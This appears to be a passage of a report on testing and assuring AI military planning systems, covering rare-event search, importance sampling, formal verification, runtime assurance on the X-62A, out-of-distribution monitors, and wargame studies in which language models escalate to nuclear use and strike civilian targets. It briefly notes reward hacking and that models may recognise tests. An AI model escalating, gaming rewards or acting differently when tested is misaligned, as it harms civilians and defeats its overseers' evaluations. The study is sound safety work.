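The figure of 18 in 100 is not an accident rate, because the search was designed to bring the aircraft together, the starting positions already made a conflict likely, and many of the resulting encounters would be extremely rare in real flying. When the search finds nothing, testers can't tell whether the system is safe in that encounter or the search missed a failure.

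A later experiment by the same team shows how strongly failures can depend on the starting position. The team searched 2,700 starting positions for cases in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not, and kept the ten best sequences from each. The 28 near-collisions they found came from only 10 positions. A tester who used a single starting position for every run would very probably have picked one of the 2,690 where the search found none.

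To use the method on a command policy, engineers need a probability for each disturbance. They can estimate one for rain or a broken radio. But an enemy may choose a move precisely because it looks unlikely, and a search weighted toward likely events will rank that move low. Testers therefore also need adversarial policies like the ones that beat KataGo, which search for winning moves regardless of how likely they seem.

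### Importance sampling

Finding failures doesn't show how often they will happen, and plain simulation is a slow way to measure a rare event. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand with a relative error of 1 percent takes 10 million runs, according to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). OpSim could run one scenario that many times in about 31 hours, but a slower, more detailed simulator could not.

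Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose the radios fail in 1 percent of real battles. The testers make them fail in 500 of 1,000 simulated battles, and the policy gives bad advice in 100 of those 500 and in none of the rest. Radio failure was 50 times as common in the test as in real battles, so each bad result counts as 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2 percent. An ordinary test of 1,000 battles would have included about ten with failed radios and perhaps two bad results, too few for a reliable estimate.

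The general formula, for N test scenarios, is:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the scenarios xᵢ that ended in failure

Here p(x) is the probability of scenario x in real use, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Testers often don't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used a program to find these conditions for a self-driving car on a simulated highway. The program simulates a batch of scenarios, selects the most dangerous (usually 1 to 20 percent), and adjusts the sampling distribution q so that similar scenarios are more common in the next batch. It then repeats the process. The team reports that this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

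The correction works only if q gives a nonzero probability to every scenario in which a failure can occur, a condition that *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states. If the testers never put refugees on the simulated roads, the estimate omits failures involving them.

The probabilities p also have to be right. O'Kelly and colleagues learned theirs from recordings of real highway traffic. They acknowledge that the result is meaningful only if such a distribution can be estimated. No army has comparable recordings of brigade battles against its next enemy. If the radios really fail in 10 percent of battles, the failure rate in the example is 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

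### From the training simulator to limited use

All these searches and estimates inherit the simulator's errors. According to DoD's guidebook, automated adversarial testing tools assume an accredited simulator, meaning one that officials have approved for the purpose. A sensible test programme therefore tests the policy in successive settings that share fewer of the training simulator's errors, although each trial costs more.

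Testing starts in the training simulator because it is fast enough to run thousands of scenarios. If the policy fails there, the developers can reject or retrain it before anyone spends money on an exercise.

Next, testers can run the policy in a second simulator, preferably one that a different team built from different data. A policy that relies on an error in the first simulator will usually do worse in the second. Engineers can't tell from the disagreement which simulator is wrong, but they know where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence if the simulators share a source, because two programs that calculate losses from the same Army tables will agree even if the tables are wrong.

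To move a policy from OpSim to another simulator, engineers would have to translate the second simulator's output into the fixed list of inputs that the OpSim network accepts. The Army Research Laboratory trained separate policies for Tiger Claw in StarCraft II and OpSim, so its results don't show how well a policy trained in one simulator would perform in the other.

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research are inadequate for American military programs because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. Government testers who have their own simulator depend less on the developer's, but they still need a working copy of the trained policy.

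Live exercises add real terrain, late and contradictory reports, and tired staff. In its manual on the operational testing of AI, DoD (2024) tells testers to combine live and simulated forces, which lets them explore dangerous failures safely. For example, a real headquarters might command two real companies and ten simulated ones. DoD also asks testers to check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which requires people to take part in the test.

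Armies hold too few exercises to establish a low failure rate. Ten exercises without a failure would again give an upper bound of 25.9 percent. Exercises are more useful for checking the simulator's individual predictions, because each one supplies hundreds of measurements. Testers should record the exact input the system received, because restaging the same attack may not reproduce a failure. According to the DoD guidebook, very small differences in input can sharply change a learned system's output.

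Limited use is the last stage of testing and the first with a real enemy, who may behave unlike any simulated Red force. A staff can plan as usual while the system makes recommendations that nobody acts on, and compare the two afterwards. The staff can then let the system advise on decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the timing of supply convoys. But good advice on convoys is little evidence that the system will advise well on river crossings, so each wider use needs its own evidence.

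### Retesting after an update

Each trial is evidence about only one set of weights. When developers retrain the network, they change many weights at once, and a change that improves its attacks can spoil its defence. Even retraining on the same data can produce a different model, according to DoD's manual. The 2,995 clean trials of the old policy therefore don't put a bound on the new policy's failure rate.

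The scenarios, the definition of failure and the checks on the simulator remain useful for testing the new policy. Testers can rerun all the scenarios on it and search for what has become worse. Lee and colleagues adapted their stress test for this search by running two simulators side by side from the same seeds, one with each version of a system. The search is rewarded when one version fails and the other doesn't.

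They used this to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. The search found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X, and a search of the same size found 39 that happened only with TCAS. ACAS X was safer overall, but it failed in some encounters that TCAS handled. A test that only compared averages would have shown the improvement and missed those failures. The same search could look for battles that last month's version of a command policy handled well and this month's doesn't.

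Testers can easily repeat simulated tests, but an army can't repeat a brigade exercise after every update. If the developers retrain the system monthly, last year's exercise tested a version that nobody uses any more. Testers can run the old and new versions on the inputs recorded in the exercise and see how often their outputs match. If they nearly always match, the old evidence is more relevant, though even a few differences can matter.

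Test scenarios also become less informative once developers have trained the system on them, because success then shows only that the training worked, as with KataGo and the original ring attack. The manual requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from the developers and to enlarge it over time. Withholding data may not be enough with language models, since some can recognise that they are being tested.

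### American test guidance

The same manual, as DoD issued it in December 2024, does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. DoD promised to update it when test procedures for these systems mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. Its rules on withheld data and retesting would suit a system that learned in simulated battles, but testers of such a system don't have to follow them.

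DoD's February 2025 guidebook covers reinforcement learning and makes detecting "reward hacking", in which a system earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, a key task for testers. But guidebooks have less force than manuals. According to CSIAC (2025), a DoD information centre, manuals set out what is required and guidebooks explain how to do it. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes test guidance as generally optional. A program manager who is short of time can therefore skip the document that covers reinforcement learning.

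DoD published another guidebook, on autonomous systems (DoD, 2025), that September. Software that only recommends plans fits that category poorly.

Officials broadly agree on how testing should change. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) recommends treating testing as a process that starts with the system's design, instead of a single event. GAO found that DoD's test policies largely failed to require early involvement of testers or repeated rounds of testing in the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. The audit covered weapons in general, but a single test at the end would be less adequate for a system that changes with every retraining than for most others. DoD accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, although it had ordered a reduction in test oversight the month before GAO's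 report appeared.

DoD's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page still online in 2026, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

The guidebook's advice on people working with AI also states that test outcomes alone will be insufficient for judging a system because "the coverage is too sparse". It says testers must also build instruments into the decision-making software to find out whether the system made its decisions for valid reasons. This is reasonable when a few dozen scenarios have to represent a whole war. For a policy like OpSim's, however, testers must again rely on imperfect tools such as saliency maps and decision trees.

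## Formal proofs and limits enforced during operation

However many situations testers try, a policy may still fail in one they left out. Formal verification addresses this by proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a defined set. Engineers can also enforce limits during operation, without changing the network, by blocking or replacing any recommendation that breaks a stated rule. Neither approach requires anyone to understand why the network makes a recommendation, but a proof requires access to its weights.

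### How a proof works

Engineers first define a set of inputs, such as every report that places an enemy tank between two and five kilometres away. They then state the property that the network's output must have. A program turns the network and the opposite of the property into equations and inequalities, and searches the set for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies them all. If the program shows that none exists, the property holds for the whole set, even though it contains infinitely many inputs.

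Most of the difficulty comes from a component called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a toy network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(2 − x)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 2 when x is between 0 and 3. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU gives zero, so y = 2 − x, which is at most 2. Between 1 and 2, both ReLUs are active and y is always 1. Between 2 and 3, the second ReLU gives zero, so y = x − 1, which is again at most 2, and the proof is complete. If the property had been that y never exceeds 1.5, x = 0 would be a counterexample.

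When each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these settings, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. The solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to mismatch, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after it has had to repair the same ReLU five times.

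The test case was ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a table of more than two gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

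| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead | Proved for 42 networks in each case | 11 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
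| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The last counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the row above occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks. It was therefore difficult to state what the system should do, even though it had only five inputs and five possible answers.

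Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result. They also did not prove that aircraft following the network's advice would avoid each other, which would have required a model of how the aircraft move in addition to the network.

### Verification tools in 2026

Developers of tools for verifying neural networks compete every year on a shared set of problems. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven entered in 2026.

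The best tools now calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds for each part of the network and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. In the toy network, each ReLU gives at most 2 when x is between 0 and 3, so the simplest upper bound on y is 4. This bound is too loose to be useful because it ignores that the two ReLUs can't both reach 2 for the same x. If the tool splits the range at x = 1 and x = 2 and recalculates, the upper bound on y is 2 in each of the three smaller ranges.

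*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The original attempts at some of these questions took days or never finished.

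A network's size alone no longer prevents formal verification. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property concerned only small changes to the pixels of one picture, a very narrow set of inputs. The same tool resolved only 38 of 60 deliberately difficult questions about much smaller image classifiers.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also harder to verify. The competition used image transformers with only two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this set was unlikely to expose false proofs because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the properties, had removed those for which a standard search found a counterexample. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the competition as incorrect.

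Verification tools have bugs too. In one competition, the fourth-place tool had 94 answers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner had one. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to output their proofs as a long-term goal, which would let a separate program check them.

For a command policy like OpSim's, the length of a battle is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. A proof about the network covers only one order, but a plan emerges from about 300 rounds of orders, and the simulator computes a new situation after each round. To prove something about the whole plan, engineers would have to encode the simulator too. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, which combined a controller with a model of the system it controls and covered every state within set limits. Three tools solved all 12, but those systems had between two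 and six variables, while OpSim's network takes in 481 numbers.

### Two properties for a plan recommender

Suppose a system recommends a route for each unit in a brigade, and its developers want to guarantee two things. The no-go property is that no unit ever enters a prohibited area Z, such as the grounds of a hospital:

position of unit i at time t is outside Z, for every unit i and every time t

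The stability property is that small errors in the reports do not change the recommendation. If x is the current report and δ is the largest error to allow for, then:

plan(x′) = plan(x), for every x′ whose entries each differ from those of x by at most δ

A short program can check the no-go property on the finished plan. It tests whether any stretch of any route crosses the boundary of Z, and rejects the plan if one does. The check is the same whether a neural network, a language model or a captain drew the route. It works even if the supplier keeps the weights secret, and it needs no changes when the developers retrain the network. Programs can check rules about fuel, bridge weight limits and two units using one road at the same time in the same way.

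Proving in advance that the network obeys the no-go rule for every possible report would be far more work, and the only added benefit would be that no plan is rejected for breaking the rule. A network that often breaks it will have its plans rejected, perhaps when the staff has no time to wait for another.

The stability property cannot be checked from the finished plan alone, because it depends on what the system would have recommended if the reports had been slightly different. Testing the system on a few thousand altered reports may expose a failure, but only a proof covers every alteration within a given range. Katz and colleagues checked this kind of stability for one ACAS Xu network around five chosen inputs. The advice around three of them stayed the same for every change up to the largest size tested, but smaller changes were enough to alter it around the other two.

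Developers can't sensibly demand stability everywhere. Any system that recommends the northern route in some situations and the southern route in others must switch somewhere in between, and near that point a tiny change in the reports will change the plan. Developers therefore have to choose the situations in which a switch would be unacceptable.

### "Proportionate" and "tactically sound"

Commanders care about some requirements that nobody can write down so neatly. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. A developer might express this as:

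C ≤ k × M

where C is the expected number of civilian casualties, M is the military advantage and k is the number of casualties that each unit of advantage can justify. The program could then check every plan, but the law gives no value for k and no unit for M. The advantage of destroying a bridge depends on whether the enemy has another one and on what the commander intends to do next week. If the developers choose numbers for all this, a proof shows only that the plan satisfies their formula, and a lawyer could still call the attack disproportionate.

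"Tactically sound" raises a similar problem. Officers learn to keep a reserve, and a program can easily check that a plan holds back a fifth of the force. But a commander may be right to commit everything to stop a breakthrough. The developers can add an exception, but then they have to define a breakthrough, and experienced officers will soon think of another exception.

Partial rules are still useful. An army can forbid any strike whose blast would reach more than a set number of people according to a population map. This blocks some of the worst plans with little effort. But a strike that harms three people to destroy an empty shed would pass, so staff and lawyers can't assume that a strike is proportionate because it passes.

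### Action masking and shielding

The simplest way to enforce a rule during operation is action masking, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. In OpSim, Park and colleagues masked the order to fire unless the unit had detected its target well enough. Suppose the network gives a probability of 60 percent to firing, 30 percent to moving north and 10 percent to holding still. If the unit hasn't detected its target well enough, the software sets the probability of firing to zero and rescales the others to 75 and 25 percent. The policy then chooses the alternative to firing using these new probabilities.

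A mask prevents a policy from taking the forbidden action during training, so the policy gets no feedback that would teach it to avoid that action. If engineers remove the mask after training, the policy may start firing when there is no target.

A mask checks only the current order, but an order that is harmless now can make trouble unavoidable later. Suppose a supply truck has fuel for 60 kilometres and the only depot is 25 kilometres behind it. The truck has enough fuel to drive another 20 kilometres forward, so that order breaks no fuel rule. But it would arrive with fuel for 40 kilometres and be 45 kilometres from the depot, so it could not get back.

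Shielding deals with this by looking ahead. Before the system goes into use, engineers write a simplified model of what can happen after each order and mark the states to avoid, such as a truck stranded without fuel. A program then works backwards from the marked states to find the safe states, which are those from which some sequence of orders is certain to avoid the marked ones. During operation, the shield blocks any order that could take the system out of the safe states. It would let the truck go forward no more than 17.5 kilometres. The shield can give the policy a list of allowed orders or replace a blocked order with one calculated to be safe.

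The guarantee holds only for the simplified model. If the enemy blows up the depot and the model doesn't include that event, the truck is stranded despite the guarantee. Adding events makes the model more realistic but shrinks the safe set. Once the model allows the enemy to destroy any depot at any time, no order to drive forward is safe.

### Runtime assurance on the X-62A

Runtime assurance places a separate, simpler mechanism between the system and whatever carries out its orders. The mechanism checks each command and, when a limit is close, substitutes a backup action that engineers designed beforehand. As long as this mechanism works, nobody has to verify the complicated system.

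The US Air Force has tried this on the X-62A, also known as VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for testing flight software. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a mechanism called Guardrails that they flew on it in September 2024. Its engineers supply a model of how the aircraft moves, a list of limits and a backup manoeuvre, which here was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Guardrails then repeats these steps throughout the flight:

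1. It reads the aircraft's current position, speed and attitude.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the backup turn now.
3. It finds h, the smallest margin along that path between the aircraft and any limit.
4. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command according to h.

The mixing formula is:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

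The constant β sets how early the mechanism steps in. If β is 0.01 per foot, a margin of 500 feet gives the backup less than 1 percent of the weight, and a margin of 100 feet gives it 37 percent. The pilot keeps some control until the margin reaches zero, when the backup takes over completely. Older mechanisms switch abruptly from the pilot to the backup.

Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, flown over five flights. Pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load a pilot feels in a hard turn or climb. In one test, a pilot tried to push the aircraft above 22,700 feet and then below 18,700, and it stayed within both limits.

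In the model used for the g-force test, the load on the aircraft follows the command smoothly and never overshoots, so restricting the command to between 0.2 and 4 g guarantees that the load stays in that range. In flight, the measured load briefly went outside the guaranteed range by a fraction of a g, which was too small to matter here. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind.

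A human flew the aircraft in all these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related mechanism on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but in a simulation of the X-62A. The mechanism kept the simulated aircraft clear of collisions and out of forbidden airspace after the researchers tuned its settings.

AI agents have flown the real aircraft with other safeguards. The first flights were in December 2022, according to *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agents later flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within about 2,000 feet of it, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Defense News' *US Air Force stages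 dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that two pilots sat in the cockpit on these flights and never had to take over. Officials declined to say how often the AI won.

The programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. This quick turnaround is probably the strongest practical argument for runtime assurance. Retraining a network makes much of the old test evidence doubtful, but the evidence for a separate safeguard still holds because the safeguard hasn't changed.

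Flight tests also take place under restrictions that no commander could impose on a war. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned test of a neural-network controller, restricts flights to clear weather and to a band of altitudes that keeps the aircraft away from the ground. It also requires testing every scenario in simulation first.

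The method is difficult to transfer from aircraft to battle plans because mixing works for commands that are numbers, such as a rate of roll, but not for most military choices. If one plan routes a unit north of a lake and the other routes it south, the average of the two routes runs into the water. The mechanism would have to switch completely from one plan to the other.

Enforcing limits during operation would also require a backup plan that is reliably safe. An aircraft at 20,000 feet can nearly always turn round and fly level, but a brigade under fire has no equivalent. If it holds its position, the enemy's artillery may destroy it, and if it withdraws, it may expose the brigade next to it. For a decision-support system, the practical backup is to withhold the recommendation and let the staff use its own plan. This is an advantage over a system that acts by itself, but only if the staff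 has a plan ready.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether the input resembles anything in the training data, without evaluating the recommendation. The simplest version stores the lowest and highest training values of each input variable and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. This misses unfamiliar combinations of familiar conditions, such as heavy rain with jammed radios. Better monitors measure how far the whole situation is from the nearest training examples, or use the network's confidence as a sign of familiarity.

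Engineers then choose a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar situations but raises more false alarms in familiar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) measured both kinds of error for a classifier of small photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, a monitor based on the network's plain confidence wrongly accepted 34.7 percent of images from an unfamiliar collection. The paper's own method, ODIN, slightly adjusts the image and the confidence scores to bring out the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. It wrongly accepted 4.3 percent.

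These figures come from photographs and may not carry over to battles. If they do, a monitor that rejects 5 percent of familiar situations would raise about 15 false alarms in an OpSim battle of 300 steps. A staff that gets one every 20 steps will probably start to ignore the alarms.

An unfamiliar input is also only a rough sign of a bad recommendation, because the policy may handle a new situation well and can fail in one it has met many times. Deception makes the sign less reliable, because an enemy who sends empty trucks as a decoy wants them to look like an ordinary column, and the input may then seem familiar.

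### Allowed plans and good plans

A plan can satisfy every prohibition in this section and still lose the war. For example, a plan that leaves every unit where it is never sends one into a prohibited area, fires without a target or strands a truck.

Developers can respond by adding positive requirements, for example that the brigade reaches its objective with at least 80 percent of its vehicles. Unlike compliance with the no-go rule, meeting this requirement depends on what the enemy does. A program can check it in a simulator, but the result is then subject to the simulator's errors. Requiring the plan to succeed whatever the enemy does would rule out almost every attack, since some enemy response defeats nearly any plan. A checker can therefore apply strict rules to what the friendly side controls, such as routes and fuel, but has to rely on prediction for anything the enemy influences.

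Such checks are still worth having. Armies also give human officers rules of engagement and no-strike lists, without expecting these to turn a poor officer into a good one. A check that always catches routes through hospital grounds is valuable even if it cannot assess whether to attack at dawn.

Even this narrow guarantee depends on accurate data. The ACAS Xu proofs cover encounters in which the network's inputs place another aircraft directly ahead. If a faulty sensor places that aircraft off to the side, the network may output "clear of conflict" without contradicting the proof. Similarly, OpSim's mask would allow fire at a wooden decoy that the sensors had detected clearly, and a route check can't protect a refugee camp that is missing from the map.

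Engineers can allow for ordinary position errors by widening every prohibited area, for example by 200 metres if reported positions are accurate to within 200 metres. They can also give the checker its own source of data, so that one false report doesn't mislead both the policy and its safeguard. Neither measure is enough against an enemy who can shift satellite navigation positions by several kilometres and corrupt both sources at once. The X-62A flights provide little evidence on this point because, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

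## Language-model advisers in simulated crises

The policies described so far learned by fighting simulated battles. Some newer planning systems instead use a language model, a neural network trained to continue a piece of text. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several that the US military has ordered. They include Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from a Meta model to draft courses of action, and Thunderforge, a planning and wargaming system for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. A language model can write out reasons for its plan, so it appears to explain its choices, which OpSim's network could not do. But when researchers put such models in charge of countries in simulated crises, the models often escalated.

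### From prompt to plan

Unlike OpSim's network, a language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes military history, doctrine and Cold War strategy. Developers then usually train it to give answers that human raters prefer.

A language-model adviser receives a situation as ordinary text, called a prompt, instead of a fixed list of numbers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the prompts put the model in charge of one nation's foreign and military policy, described every nation, summarised events so far and listed the available actions. They instructed the model to write up to 250 words of private reasoning, followed by its chosen actions.

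The model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. The reasoning comes first, so it can influence the choice of actions. An ordinary program then reads the actions and adjusts figures such as each nation's military strength. A second language model summarises the consequences, and the summary goes into the next day's prompt.

The simulation tests the model but does not train it, so the model's weights stay the same throughout. The model can respond to a failed attack mentioned in the prompt, but it starts each game with no memory of earlier ones.

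### The 2024 studies

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training on human preferences. In each run, a single model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident. The team ran each scenario ten times per model, for a total of 150 runs.

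The team scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In the scenario without an incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days in any scenario, and all built up their armed forces.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario without an incident, nuclear attacks made up only 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, but each run contained nearly 600 actions, so GPT-3.5 averaged more than one nuclear attack per simulated fortnight. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions, or 20 per run.

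In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a two-move crisis game. The experts, organised into 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, and in each simulation one model wrote the discussion for an entire six-person team. There were 21 possible actions, and the researchers simulated 80 games for each configuration.

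GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels. Counting matches gives every action equal weight, although a mismatch over opening fire matters more than several over sanctions.

The models also imitated real teams poorly. The simulated players' discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the teams chose. If a staff asked one model to play several officers to get a range of opinions, it would probably get the same opinion from each.

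### Strikes on civilian targets

Drinkall adapted Rivera's simulation to see which targets a model would strike. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 runs of an air conflict, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Each run had six nations and lasted 14 turns, and each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

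Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 66.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 percent. These rates did not differ significantly by region. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have made the models look more careful.

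Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which 15 of the 30 options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The menu also listed a hospital as a possible target, which no competent staff would do. A simple check on the finished plan, like the one for prohibited areas, would have blocked every strike labelled civilian. It would have done less about dual-use strikes, because their lawfulness depends on proportionality. Every model ordered about 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per run.

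### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 in total. The games used seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

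The leaders had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each option had a number on an escalation ladder, but the models received only the descriptions. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that moved it one to three rungs up the ladder.

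Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels of the ladder.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
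| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of all actions.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of cases and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 percent of its games. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, though, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

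The 95 percent figure may slightly overstate deliberate nuclear use. It counts every action from "limited nuclear use" upwards, including two that are worded as threats. Claude once explained its choice of a strategic nuclear threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The figures in the table also include accidents, which caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars. Even allowing generously for threats and accidents, nuclear use was extremely common.

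### The missing objective

In 2026, War on the Rocks published an experiment that its designers had expected to produce similar results. AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a disputed border. The players described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

In the first case, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon in use.

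These results seem at odds with Payne's 95 percent, but they come from only three cases, with a few runs each. By the same calculation as for any clean test record, three runs without nuclear use are compatible with nuclear use in up to 63 percent of games. The designers also point out that their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it set no goals and allowed a free choice of moves, and that they don't know which difference mattered.

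### Training data or game design

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may escalate because of their training text. Scholars of international relations, they suggest, write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and models may have picked up this emphasis. They present this as a hypothesis that needs testing. War on the Rocks quotes a similar argument from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think the training text leans heavily towards coercion and deterrence. The War on the Rocks experimenters propose instead that escalation comes from the objectives of the game.

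Payne's rules favour escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. Strategic threats also count for much less until one side has reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which is another reason to cross that threshold. The models were not given the formula, but they had information about which side was gaining territory.

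The scenario texts also encourage escalation. In the first-strike scenario, both leaders are told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another scenario describes the overthrow of the leader's government and then says that "all options must be considered". It would be surprising if such strong hints did not affect a model's choices, and they might well affect human players too.

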